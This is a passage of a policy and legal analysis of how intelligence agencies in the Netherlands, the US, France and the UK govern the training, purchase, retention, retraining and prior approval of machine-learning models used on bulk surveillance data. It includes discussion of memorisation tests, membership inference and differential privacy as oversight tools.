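The finding that matters most for training concerns bulk datasets that certain departments used to support the services' work, not directly to produce intelligence. The committee gives improving "models or applications" as one example of support, but doesn't say what the models did or whether they used machine learning. The services had decided that the usual regime did not cover such work, so they did not apply the statutory retention periods or the rules on data reduction, and set no access levels for these datasets.

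In their defence, the services pointed out that only a limited number of staff could access the data, and that these staff worked separately from the intelligence teams. The committee accepted this as a reasonable safeguard in practice. But it found no exception for support work in the law, and held that this use of the data was unlawful. It added that support work also intrudes on privacy.

This contradicts the idea that training falls outside the rules because no investigator sees the data. A Dutch service could apparently still train a model lawfully if it had a proper purpose and followed the ordinary rules. The committee also suggested that lawmakers could create a specific legal basis for support work, with a defined list of purposes and suitable safeguards, possibly including the separation of staff.

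The committee found no sign that the services used improper algorithms in their analysis. In the cases it examined, however, staff were looking up particular details in datasets of identifying information, for instance to link a phone number to a name, which is very different from using a learned model to score everyone in a dataset. The report acknowledges that the services also analyse more complex data, such as airline passenger records, to find unknown threats, but its case study did not test that kind of use.

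The committee's criticism of the access logs also applies to training. The logs showed who had requested which data, but often not whether that person had been entitled to it at the time, because staff change departments and authorisation rules change. They also did not distinguish a search from further processing, so copying five million records into a training program might leave much the same trace as reading one line.

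The committee also wanted the services to improve "data lineage", the ability to trace data from its source to the reports that rely on it. A model adds steps to trace, because a dataset helps to train the model, the model flags a person, and an analyst writes a report about that person. If the service hasn't recorded each step, a reviewer who finds that it used the dataset unlawfully can't tell which reports are affected.

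### The ministers' reply

In the Dutch government's response of 1 July 2026, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the interior and defence ministers accepted 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations in whole or in part. An internal memo to the interior minister described 13 recommendations as exceptionally many for this committee.

The ministers agreed that the policy on support work had no legal basis, but left the remedy to a planned revision of the intelligence act. Until then, the services will discuss interim arrangements with the committee. The reply does not commit them to stopping the work in the meantime.

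It also presents the practice as less intrusive than the committee's finding might suggest. The Dutch government says that support datasets contain mostly technical data and very little personal data, and that they never go in bulk to intelligence teams. If the services want to use one directly in an investigation, the full rules apply. The policy covers test data, data for enriching other data, data for technical or cryptological research, and data needed to carry out surveillance powers. Training is not on the list, though engineers could easily describe it as technical research. The new act will need to settle whether training is covered, because training a model on stolen passenger records differs from checking that a database loads correctly.

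The ministers promised better logs, as detailed as is technically feasible. They also agreed to study ways of improving data lineage, but warned about the storage and computing capacity this would require.

The recommendation they rejected would have required a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together. They argued that current rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that joint assessment would probably push fairly harmless datasets into the stricter access levels. This objection is fair against a general rule but weaker for training, where engineers often combine datasets deliberately. A list of phone subscribers and a table of phone locations may each reveal little about a named person, but a model trained on both can connect names with movements.

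### What does a trained model keep?

How strict the rules should be depends partly on whether a model still contains the records after training. A model consists of weights and does not store the records as files, but some models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

A language model learns by predicting the next word and adjusting its weights when it is wrong. General patterns are enough to predict the end of a common phrase but not a particular person's phone number, so the model can only reduce its error on the number by encoding it. If the same message appears 50 times in the data, training adjusts the weights towards it 50 times. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), a law journal article, notes that models are most likely to memorise frequent or unusual sequences. Intercepted data may contain a lot of both, since people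 forward messages and repeat names, addresses and account numbers.

Reviewers can test for memorisation by giving the model the start of a training record and checking whether it produces the rest. If the model completes none of 10,000 randomly chosen records, they can be 95% confident that it would complete fewer than about 0.03% of all the records under the same test. In a set of ten million, that could still be up to about 3,000 records, and a better prompt might extract more.

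A membership test asks a different question, namely whether a particular record was in the training data at all. The tester measures how surprising the model finds the record. For a text of n words, the average surprise is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word. The tester then compares this with the surprise of a similar model that never saw the record. If the first model is much less surprised, it probably trained on that record. These tests tend to work poorly on very large models that have seen each document only once.

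Even a poor test for whether records were used in training can help an inspector find out whether an agency used a whole dataset. Suppose a test detects only 2% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. It is nearly worthless for determining whether one person's record was used. But if an inspector tests 10,000 records from a dataset that the agency denies having used, about 100 flags, give or take 20, would be expected if the denial is true. About 200 flags would be strong evidence that the agency did use the dataset. The inspector would first have to check the 1% rate on similar records that were certainly not in the training data.

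Developers can limit both problems with differential privacy. During training they cap the influence of each record and add random noise, so that the finished model would probably have been much the same without any one of them. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

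A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The share of true members that a membership test detects can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can detect at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives nearly 3,000%, so it doesn't limit what such a test can detect. A reviewer who hears that a model is "differentially private" should ask for ε and what counts as one record. If each message counts as a separate record, someone with 50 messages in the data has much weaker protection than ε suggests.

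Feldman argues that developers can now manage the risk of memorisation by combining such noise with output filters, deliberate attempts to extract data, and logs of the model's output. One technique Feldman cites, by Ahmed Frikha and colleagues (2025), intervenes on a model's internal features. In tests, it reduced leaks of personal information to zero and preserved more than 99% of the model's usefulness. This is encouraging, but a test covers only the kinds of information and the prompts that the researchers tried. An output filter also leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who obtained them could run the model without the filter.

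### Does buying a model count as collecting the data in it?

An agency can buy a model instead of training one, but commercial language models are trained on huge amounts of text that includes personal information. US rules limit how long an agency may keep information it has "collected" about Americans, who may search it and who may receive it. If buying a model counted as collection, these limits would apply to data that the agency had never seen.

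Government lawyers concluded in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (October 2024) that acquiring a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not generally count as collecting its training data. It depends on the facts, particularly whether the agency can access the data in its original form and has "the authorization and intent to do so". The ability to extract a few memorised records would therefore probably not count as collection by itself.

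Joshua Geltzer, the National Security Council lawyer who oversaw the work, explained the reasoning to the New York Times. Savage reports in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data* that the lawyers worried applying the privacy rules at the point of purchase would severely inhibit experiments with the technology.

The guidance focuses on what the model produces. Suppose an analyst asks a purchased model about a freight broker in Chicago and it gives a home address that the agency did not have. If the analyst copies, saves or uses the address, the agency is presumed to have collected it, and the normal limits apply from then on. If the agency already held the address, the answer generally does not count as new collection.

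This is a workable rule, but an overseer can check compliance only if the agency keeps a record of the exchange. The U.S. Intelligence Community tells agencies to explore ways of marking information about Americans so they can trace it to the model that produced it. It also asks them to consider "what documentation, if any, is appropriate" when an analyst writes a prompt designed to return such information. Savage points out that it requires neither step.

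*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of foundation models, argues that policymakers must consider removing personal data from training data altogether, and that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models. This goes much further than the US guidance, which only tells agencies to review what a model was trained on "to the extent reasonable and practicable". Removing all personal data would protect people better, but it would be very hard to do with text from billions of web pages, and an intelligence agency has little say in how a company builds a general-purpose product.

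Stricter rules apply if the agency trains the model further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. It must then follow its privacy guidelines for any protected information it uses. Before using anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it should coordinate with the Justice Department and the office of the director of national intelligence. The rules on searching the original data may also apply to prompts. The guidance does not authorise agencies to share a model fine-tuned on collected information, so each proposal to share one needs separate consideration.

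Feldman argues that these rules make little sense for a model, because a prompt doesn't retrieve a record and an agency can't share less of a model the way it can share fewer pages of a file. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on fine-tuning and buy commercial models they can't inspect, and proposes a safe harbour for models with proven privacy protections. Feldman also argues that the law should distinguish storing information from learning from it, and attach duties to what users can see.

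The mismatch exists, but Feldman probably overstates its effects. The article's main example of fine-tuning in US national security is Defense Llama, which was trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. That material contains little or no protected personal information, so most of the rules would not affect it. A test based only on what users see would also not address the objection about purpose. A model that scores people as possible couriers never shows users a training record, but the data of the people in those records has still been used to build a surveillance tool.

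Feldman also complains that the guidance favours connecting a model to a separate database over fine-tuning it. The model then looks up documents in the database, and its weights do not change. This can be slower and less fluent, but it has a large advantage for overseers because the agency can still log each look-up and delete a document when its retention period ends.

The lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. The guidance's status has also been doubtful since June 2026, because it relies partly on the framework of NSM-25, a memorandum that President Trump withdrew that month. The agencies' underlying privacy guidelines come from an older executive order and do not depend on NSM-25.

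### What happens to the model when the data must go?

In the Netherlands, a service may keep a bulk dataset obtained through special powers such as hacking for 18 months. A minister can extend this by a year at a time, but the oversight committee, CTIVD, can block the extension. Without an extension, the service has to destroy the data, which CTIVD describes as making it disappear from the systems permanently and irreversibly. In 2022 CTIVD's complaints division ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets. If either service had trained a model on one of them, it would have had to decide what to do with the model.

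The Dutch report's chapter on destruction does not mention trained models. On a literal reading, a model that can reproduce a record from a destroyed dataset still contains that record, so the service has not fully destroyed the data. The law's requirements are much less clear if the model has only learned from the dataset how people abbreviate street names. The report's closest finding concerns "quick scans", short summaries of a dataset's contents and structure that the services kept after destroying the dataset. The committee recommended shorter retention of data from this preparatory stage, but did not set a rule for everything an agency derives from a dataset.

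British and American rules don't settle the question either. The UK code leaves open whether an agency may keep a model that it trained before a commissioner refused authorisation. The US guidance applies retention rules to fine-tuning "where applicable", without explaining how to apply them to a model's weights.

Feldman warns that if one document in the training data has to be deleted, an agency may have to discard the whole model. Engineers have no reliable way to find and remove a single document's influence among billions of weights. According to a 2025 review by Sijia Liu and colleagues, which Feldman cites, researchers often treat retraining from scratch without the data as the gold standard. Faster methods adjust the existing model until it no longer seems to produce the information, but a different prompt may still retrieve it.

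Agencies can sometimes avoid retraining a model from scratch. If an agency fine-tuned a commercial model, it can go back to the version it bought and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the deleted document. An agency that builds its own models can divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a small model on each and combine their answers. Deleting one record then means retraining one small model. Twenty deletions scattered at random would affect about 13 of the 20 models, but if each dataset has its own part, the expiry of a whole dataset affects only one. However, 20 models trained on small amounts of data are usually less accurate than one trained on everything.

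Both methods require the agency to know which data went into which model. The MIVD would have struggled with this, since the committee could not establish which datasets some of the MIVD's unlawfully stored data belonged to. An agency also needs to know which other systems depend on the model. The U.S. Code requires the director of national intelligence's policies to include guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. This requirement was probably meant to prevent breakdowns, but the tracking would also help an inspector find a second model that had learned from the first one's output.

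A reasonable rule would let an agency keep a model after its training data expires if the agency could lawfully have used the data for the model's purpose, and if tests find no sign that the model can reproduce people's records. If the model fails the tests, the agency should retrain or destroy it. If the agency should never have had the data, the case for destroying the model is stronger, even if it passes the tests, because otherwise the agency would benefit from breaking the law.

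To find out whether a model has memorised a record, the tester needs the record. Once the agency has destroyed the dataset, neither its engineers nor an inspector can run this test, so they need to run it before the deadline for destroying the data and keep the results.

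## Can a court or commission approve an algorithm before it runs?

France requires an independent check before an intelligence service starts using one kind of automated selection. Since 2015, French law has let the services search for suspicious patterns in the connection data (who contacted whom, when and from where) of everyone who uses a telecoms network. Officials call this technique "the algorithm". The prime minister must authorise each algorithm after an opinion from the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), an independent commission of senior judges, members of parliament and an outside expert.

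Other French surveillance techniques target a person, even if the service does not yet know the person's name. An algorithm searches for people who behave in a specified way, so the commission has no suspect to consider and has to judge the software itself.

### How France approves an algorithm

The rules are in article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code. Parliament rewrote the article in August 2026 through a military planning law, *Loi n°2026-791 programmation militaire* (2026).

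Designing an algorithm takes about 18 months, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of eight members of parliament who can see classified material. The CNCTR takes part in the design, although the law does not require it to. *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (Jourda, 2026), a report for the Senate's law committee, quotes the commission's account of this work. The commission examines the proposed settings and how the algorithm works, then goes back and forth with the intelligence service until they have adjusted the settings or even the underlying design. In an invented example, the domestic intelligence service wants to find phones that contact any number on a list of terrorist recruiters and then go silent for a week. The commission might ask how many people go silent for a week because they are on holiday.

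The service then makes a formal request. Only six specialised services may do so. The prime minister's authorisation must specify the algorithm's "design parameters", which must be relevant and suited to its purpose. The law sets no minimum precision or recall and prescribes no test, so the commission has to decide what is good enough.

The Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), an office under the prime minister, runs the algorithm instead of the service that requested it, and immediately destroys any data the algorithm does not flag. When the algorithm raises an alert, the service must make a second request to learn whose phone it was. The prime minister or a delegate decides whether to lift the person's anonymity, again after an opinion from the commission. Jourda explains that this step is mainly meant to control the number of alerts and to stop a malfunctioning algorithm from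 exposing a large amount of data. The service has 60 days to use the data it receives, which must then be destroyed.

The first authorisation lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four. A renewal request must include the number of detections and an analysis of how relevant they were. This information gives the commission some idea of precision, but not of recall, because the GIC has already destroyed the unflagged data.

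The 2026 law gave the commission more time and more access:

| | Before August 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an opinion on a new algorithm | 72 hours | 30 days, or 45 if it uses full web addresses |
| If the commission misses that deadline | The prime minister could go ahead | The algorithm cannot run until the Conseil d'État has ruled |
| Time for an opinion on a renewal | 24 hours | Seven days |
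| Data the commission can inspect | Data collected after an alert | Also the data that the algorithm searches |

The longer deadlines change less than they seem to. Jourda notes that the commission was already missing the 72-hour limit for algorithms because of their complexity. The new access could matter more, because it might let the commission check live traffic for cases that the algorithm fails to flag.

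The prime minister can override an unfavourable opinion from the commission, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must then rule before the algorithm can run. The ordinary procedure gives the court 24 hours, which is very little time to understand software that took 18 months to design. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment that would have allowed algorithms only after a favourable opinion from the commission, but the law still leaves the final decision to the court.

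### Eight algorithms in nine years

The services have put eight algorithms into operation since 2017, two of them in 2025, and six were still running in May 2026. The delegation attributes the small number largely to the time and staff needed to design each one. It also reports that some have not produced the expected results, but considers it too early to draw firm conclusions because the algorithms take a long time to calibrate.

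That is a fairly modest record for a technique that searches everyone's connection data. The delegation still found it useful for detecting threats that traditional surveillance would miss. The delegation published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the disappointing algorithms raised too many false alarms or missed too many real threats. Jourda both chaired the delegation and wrote the Senate report, so the two assessments are not independent.

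The CNCTR argues in its report for 2024, quoted by Jourda, that the technique is not mass surveillance because the services do not learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. This describes the safeguard well, but it settles the argument only for those who think that scanning people's data does little harm if no official sees the result.

The commission has limited capacity. Its ten-year review, CNCTR (2025), reports that it has nine members and 22 staff and has handled 835,744 requests for surveillance techniques of all kinds since it began work. In 2025 it gave an unfavourable opinion on about 0.4% of requests. That rate is weak evidence of how it judges algorithms, because there are so few of them and the commission can have a weak proposal changed long before it gives an opinion. Its president told Jourda that the commission was already at its limit and that more algorithms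 would add to the strain.

### What the Constitutional Council decided in 2025

Parliament first allowed algorithms as an experiment, and only for preventing terrorism. In 2021 it made them permanent and let them use full web addresses (URLs) as well as connection data. In 2024 it temporarily extended their use to foreign interference and threats to national defence. A 2025 law against drug trafficking was supposed to add organised crime, but opponents took the law to the Constitutional Council, which checks whether French laws comply with the constitution.

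A full web address reveals much more than a telephone record. It can show which article someone read, and the address of a search results page usually contains the search terms. French regulators call such data "mixed" because it both directs the traffic and reveals some of its content.

On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down both the extension to organised crime and the existing power to use web addresses, which it had never reviewed. It reasoned that algorithms could systematically analyse large amounts of data that might reveal the content of people's messages or reading. Parliament had allowed this for all data on the networks without setting any condition about what the addresses might reveal. The Council therefore found that the law did not strike a fair balance between public order and privacy.

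According to the official commentary on the decision, which Jourda quotes, the Council did not mean to ban the use of web addresses permanently. But parliament had to define the permitted types of data much more precisely, and could not rely on the CNCTR's review alone to protect privacy. This is a sensible limit on prior approval, because a commission can check whether an algorithm stays within the law only if the law sets limits.

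Parliament restored both powers in August 2026 with more detailed conditions. An algorithm may now use a web address only if this is strictly necessary and the address meets at least one of three conditions:

- it leads to material related to the threat, such as a terrorist group's website;
- there are serious reasons to think that the resource it leads to is being used for the threat, and Jourda gives the example of search queries with revealing keywords;
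- it has technical features that could reveal a threat, such as the pattern of a known cyberattack.

The organised crime purpose covers mainly drug and arms trafficking, and all the purposes other than terrorism expire on 1 July 2029.

A commission can fairly easily check a list of terrorist websites against the first condition. The second condition requires more judgement, because a journalist or a worried parent may type the same keywords as a recruit. Separating the technical part of an address from the revealing part would reduce the problem, but the delegation considers this unworkable and thinks it would remove much of the technique's value.

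### What the European courts require

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an agency can't list every selector in advance, but still required a bulk authorisation to identify at least the types or categories of selectors, because the choice of selectors determines which messages an analyst can read. The design parameters in a French authorisation serve a similar purpose. From them, the reviewer can learn what kind of behaviour the software will look for, but not which people it will identify.

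The EU's Court of Justice examined the French technique in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). The court called automated analysis a particularly serious intrusion because it covers everyone who uses a network, including people with no connection to terrorism. The court allowed it only while a country faces a real and serious threat to national security, either present or foreseeable, and only if a court or an independent body can review the analysis and give a binding decision.

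The judges also set conditions for the software. The models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and can't be based solely on sensitive data such as religion. A person has to re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone. The state must also check regularly that the models and criteria are reliable and up to date. This makes it hard to approve an algorithm once and then forbid all changes, because a fixed algorithm will eventually fail that check.

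The Conseil d'État applied the ruling in April 2021 and found that French law did not comply with it, because the CNCTR's opinions did not bind the prime minister. Parliament responded that July by requiring the Conseil d'État to rule whenever the prime minister overrides the CNCTR.

The Court of Justice dealt more directly with machine learning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian case about airline passenger records. The EU directive on these records allows authorities to compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official who must check the result can't do so properly, and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court, for instance as discriminatory.

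Errors were a concern in that case. The judges noted that officials who checked the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had rejected at least five out of six, so precision was at most about 17%.

The scope of this ruling is debatable. Its wording covers software that rewrites its own criteria while in use. An agency could instead train a model, freeze it and have people test it before using it, so that nothing would change without human review. But a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the court's reasons apply to both. A state that relied on the narrow wording would still need to show how an official can check a match.

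Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse their databases automatically. Hesse was already using a system built on software from the American company Palantir. The court held that linking existing records can produce new knowledge about people, and is therefore a further intrusion beyond the original collection. It found that both laws put too few limits on the data and methods the police could use, and allowed serious intrusions without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The judges warned that self-learning systems could develop their own patterns, which humans would struggle to trace, and said lawmakers could make the analysis less intrusive by excluding such systems.

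The rulings differ in whom they bind:

| Ruling | Whom it covers | Effect on intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| *Big Brother Watch* (2021) | Members of the Council of Europe, including the UK | Applies directly to bulk interception |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | EU countries that make telecoms companies process or hand over data | Applies when an agency works through the companies, as in France, but not when it collects with its own equipment |
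| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | Airlines and the national units that receive passenger data | Applies only to passenger data, which countries may not open to general intelligence work |
| German Constitutional Court (2023) | Police in Hesse and Hamburg | Not directly, but the same privacy right binds the intelligence services |
| French Constitutional Council (2025) | The French parliament and authorities | Applies directly to the algorithm |

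The clearest ruling against self-learning systems is therefore one of the least binding on intelligence agencies. The gap in Germany is smaller than it appears in the table, because the Constitutional Court had already said in a 2020 judgment on the foreign intelligence service that lawmakers might need to regulate algorithms so that independent overseers could review their use.

### When the approved model changes

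France's procedure works best for algorithms that follow fixed rules, as its own appear to. The delegation describes them as a finite series of instructions based on the services' experience, and rejects the idea that they are a "black box". Its members could read the settings of some of the algorithms and see what they were for.

The 2026 law does not clearly prevent a service from proposing a learned model. The service could attach a million weights to its request and call them design parameters. This would arguably satisfy the law's wording, but the commission would learn almost nothing about whom the model would flag.

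Changes to an approved algorithm are a harder problem. If the service adds a number to its list of recruiters, the change affects only the phones that contact that number, but retraining a model can change every weight and therefore everybody's score. Suppose the approved version of a model flags 1,000 people, including 100 real targets, and the retrained version also flags 1,000 people, including 100 real targets. Precision is 10% both times, but the two lists may have only 600 names in common, in which case a version that nobody approved has added 400 people.

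The French commission must be told about every change to an algorithm and can make recommendations. In practice, it sorts changes by their extent and effect. Minor changes need only a notification, while larger ones need a new opinion and a new authorisation, which can take the form of a renewal. An algorithm counts as new if it is given a new purpose or uses web addresses for the first time.

Members of the Assemblée nationale tried to write part of this into the law in 2026. Their version required the full procedure at renewal if the parameters were "not strictly identical" and included a significant change. The government feared that every adjustment would then need new approval. Jourda agreed and had the Senate's law committee remove the provision, preferring to let the commission judge each case. The final law does not define a significant change.

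Jourda's main example was an algorithm that detects cyberattacks from a list of web addresses. The service has to update the list as attackers change their methods. If each update needed a new authorisation, the service could have to wait 45 days or more, by which time the attackers might have moved on. This is a strong argument for letting the service update a list quickly, since a reviewer can read the new entries afterwards and see what they do, but a much weaker one for letting a retrained model into use on the same terms.

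"Extent and effect" is a good test for retraining too, but someone has to run the old and new versions on the same data to assess the effect, because the commission can't judge it by reading the new weights. As the GIC destroys unflagged data immediately, it would have to run the comparison on live traffic or a special test set. Running an unapproved version on live traffic might need authorisation, so the prime minister's original authorisation would ideally allow such comparisons, on condition that the service never sees the trial results.

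### Fresh approval, permitted ranges and continuous review

The strictest remedy is to require fresh approval whenever an agency retrains a model, so that only a version the overseer has examined can run. This creates a lot of work. Six algorithms renewed every four months produce 18 renewals a year. If all six were learned models that the services retrained every month, the commission would have 72 full reviews a year.

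Agencies object mainly to the delay. If an agency retrains a model monthly and each review takes 30 days, the version in use will always be between one and two months old. But the old version can keep running during the review, so the agency loses only the new version's improvements during that time. A month's delay may matter little for a model that recognises couriers' travel habits, but it could make a model that detects cyberattacks useless.

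The overseer could instead approve a range of changes in advance. The authorisation would fix the model's purpose and data sources, and set limits on measurable results such as the number of people flagged each week, precision on a test set and the false positive rate for particular groups. The agency could use a retrained version without asking again if its own staff had tested it and the results stayed within the limits. The US Food and Drug Administration can already approve planned changes to a medical device's AI software in advance. The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to national security, similarly exempts certain planned changes from a new assessment. Britain's category authorisations for datasets are a looser version of the same idea.

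The limits on retraining have to compare each new version with the one the overseer approved, not with the previous one. If each version may be up to 5% less precise than the last, ten retrainings can reduce precision from 20% to about 12% without breaking the rule. The overseer also needs to control the test set or replace it regularly. Otherwise the developers may gradually fit the model to the test, or the test may become outdated along with the model.

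Under continuous review, an overseer watches the system while it runs and can intervene when something changes, so less depends on the first decision. The Netherlands moved partly in this direction with a temporary law that took effect in July 2024. The law shifted some checks from the body that approves surveillance in advance to the CTIVD, which can order the services to stop. France also has some of what continuous review requires, since its commission has permanent access to the algorithms and gives an opinion each time a service wants to lift someone's anonymity. The commission would probably notice a sudden rise in alerts after a change, but it would have much more difficulty noticing that a model had stopped finding one kind of target.

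This method needs enough staff to keep watching, and the CNCTR says it has no staff to spare. Close involvement also reduces a commission's independence. A commission that has spent 18 months helping to shape an algorithm may find it awkward to conclude later that the design was wrong. It could reduce this problem by giving the later review to people who did not work on the design.

For a learned model, the most workable choice seems to be a permitted range with continuous checks, and new approval for anything outside that range. If a flag can quickly lead to an arrest or a strike, requiring new approval for every version makes more sense, because a few weeks' delay is then easier to justify than an untested change.

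French law would need at least one correction before it could work this way. If the commission misses its deadline on a new algorithm, the Conseil d'État has to rule before the algorithm can run. If it misses the seven-day deadline on a renewal, the ordinary rule applies and the prime minister can go ahead as though the commission had given its opinion. Since a service can submit a substantial change as a renewal, an overworked commission could let a very different algorithm through by not answering in time.

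## What should a reviewer ask, and what records are needed?

French law leaves the commission to work out what to ask about an algorithm. British reviewers can start from the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, which IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel issued in April 2025 and which IPCO also calls the AI Assessment Framework. It is the most detailed published checklist of questions for deciding whether a model is the right tool for a surveillance task.

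The Aid has 26 numbered questions on four stages of a model's life (concept, development, operation and exploitation of results) and nine more for an overall judgement. Many of the questions have several parts, and not all apply to every model.

Suppose a British agency wants to train the missile-parts model on its 200 confirmed buyers and 50,000 ordinary traders, then score two million people in shipping and company records to find new buyers.

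### Working a model through the Aid

At the concept stage, the panel asks whether the model is a new capability, a step change in scale, or just a replacement for something the agency already does. It then asks why a fixed rule would not be enough, and why "the past [is] a good predictor of future behaviour".

The agency can test whether a simple rule would work as well as the model. Its developers keep 40 of the buyers and 10,000 of the traders out of the training data. A simple rule, such as flagging anyone who ships machine tools through a company less than a year old, catches 30 of the 40 buyers and wrongly flags 40 of the traders. The model catches 32 and wrongly flags 10. The two extra buyers could easily be luck. The better argument for the model is that it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the two million people, compared with about 8,000 for the rule. If the results had been closer,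 the agency should have chosen the rule, because an inspector can read it.

The panel also asks what consequences each kind of error would have, and whether the model suits urgent work, routine work or both. Here a false positive might lead an analyst to read a freight agent's business records, and a false negative might let a shipment through. If a ship sails in two days, the agency could reasonably accept a longer list than it would in a routine search. The agency should decide before an emergency who can make that choice.

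A reviewer should also ask how often the agency will retrain and retest the model, who decides this, and who checks that it happens. The person who checks should not be the one who decides. If the team that built the model also checks its own compliance, it can put off retraining for a year without anyone else noticing, while the buyers switch to other ports.

The panel also asks who may change the model's settings, and when. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 takes a few seconds and could add thousands of people to the list. If any analyst can do this, a reviewer's approval of the model at 0.90 does little to limit how many people are listed.

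At the development stage, most of the questions are about where the data came from, how much of it the agency needs, how good the labels are, and what sensitive facts someone could infer from it. Shipping records do not list anyone's ethnicity, but a model may infer it from names and family businesses. The panel therefore asks whether the intrusion falls more heavily on some communities for reasons unrelated to the model's purpose. If the agency fine-tunes a supplier's model, it should also check whether its data could leak back to the supplier.

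A reviewer should also ask about "random training algorithms". Training often starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models and put different people above the threshold. Developers can usually make a run repeatable by recording the number that started the random sequence. Without that number, a reviewer may be unable to rebuild the model the agency used.

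The data the model scores in operation should match the data used to train and test it. If the training records list every shipment and the records of the two million people list only monthly totals, the test results are weak evidence of how well the model will do. The panel also asks whether the agency can deliver results in stages and stop early. Analysts could start with the 100 highest-scoring traders. If none of those leads holds up, they can stop without anyone reading the records of the other 1,900 or so.

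The last stage covers who receives the results, what training they have had, and how they report harm caused by a mistake. It also includes perhaps the most valuable question in the Aid, which is about "model chains". A reviewer should find out whether one model's results go into another model, or back into the same model's training data, without anyone checking them. Results can also shape what the agency collects next. Suppose software automatically adds the top-scoring traders to the selector list. The agency then collects their emails, which give the model more to match, so their scores may rise even though they have done nothing new.

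### What a completed assessment is worth

The Aid is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy, so an agency that answers these questions badly breaks no rule. The panel makes no decisions, and its advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner (IPCO, 2025). The panel sets no minimum standard and writes that there are "no correct or incorrect answers".

A commissioner must consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and the agency's answer can still help with that. For example, the agency might admit that it could find the same buyers with a tenth of the data. IPCO (2025) described the Aid in its spring newsletter as support for decision-makers on this kind of question.

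A completed assessment doesn't excuse a breach either. Janjeva and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling against MI5 by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal held that MI5 could not excuse unlawful handling of data by having classed it as a "high legal risk".

Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs the panel, told Computer Weekly in a 2025 interview that the panel had once looked for a way to measure intrusion numerically. Calder now doubts there will ever be one, because too much depends on context. Some of the people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed worried that numbers would create "false confidence".

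The Aid draws heavily on the framework that Janjeva and colleagues, including Calder, published in 2023. That framework grouped its questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. The panel rearranged the questions by stage and made several more precise.

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | How much control does the user have over thresholds? | Who is authorised to change settings, and when? |
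| Retraining | How long will the model last before it needs retraining? | Who decides how often to retrain, and who checks? |
| Chains | Do results pass automatically from one tool to another? | Do unchecked results enter training data, another model or future collection? |
| Alternatives | Is this a new capability or an existing process? | The same, and why would a rule not do? |

The main improvement is that several questions about the tool are now about who is responsible for it, so an inspector has someone to interview. The panel also added questions about suppliers. It left out two questions that were worth keeping: whether anonymised or artificial data would be enough for training, and whether the agency keeps its training data long enough to go back to an earlier model.

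The Aid is also slightly dated, but it was still the latest guidance on AI listed on IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page in the summer of 2026. It has no question about the standing instructions an agency writes for a language model, even though changing one sentence of them can change what the model leaves out of a summary. A reviewer can reasonably treat those instructions as a setting and ask who may edit them.

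### Which systems should a reviewer ask about?

An inspector can't use the questions until someone identifies the models. IPCO addressed this in its *Scope of Interest in AI*, which it drafted with the panel's help and published in March 2025. IPCO lists the document among its *Policy Documents*, so it has a status the Aid lacks.

IPCO counts a system as AI if, for instance, it operates autonomously, adapts to new information, or generates outputs such as text, images or predictions. This covers a great deal. The missile-parts model qualifies even if it is only a weighted sum, because its score is a prediction. According to its annual report for 2024, IPCO is interested in four kinds of use, illustrated here with invented examples:

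- supporting applications to use surveillance powers (a language model that drafts warrant applications);
- helping to carry out authorised surveillance (software that recognises a suspect's voice on a bugged line);
- analysing the data that results (the missile-parts model);
- managing how long the agency keeps data, whom it shares the data with and when it deletes it (a program that marks old intercepts as no longer useful).

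The last kind is easy to overlook. If that program wrongly marks an intercept as useless, the agency deletes it and nobody can check the decision afterwards. The program can also wrongly mark an intercept as useful, in which case the agency keeps private messages it should have destroyed.

IPCO also includes AI features built into ordinary software. For example, a supplier may add a button that summarises long files to a document viewer the agency bought years ago. Nobody approved a model, so a list compiled from purchasing records would not include this feature. An inspector who asks "Which AI systems do you have?" will probably not hear about it either. The inspector would do better to sit beside an analyst and ask what each program does with a document.

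The Scope also has an outer limit, because IPCO is concerned with AI that public authorities use in connection with investigatory powers. It does not cover a tool that sorts job applications. The limit is harder to apply when an agency buys risk scores from a company on the same terms as any other customer. The agency may not be exercising a surveillance power, in which case the model that produces the scores could fall outside the Scope.

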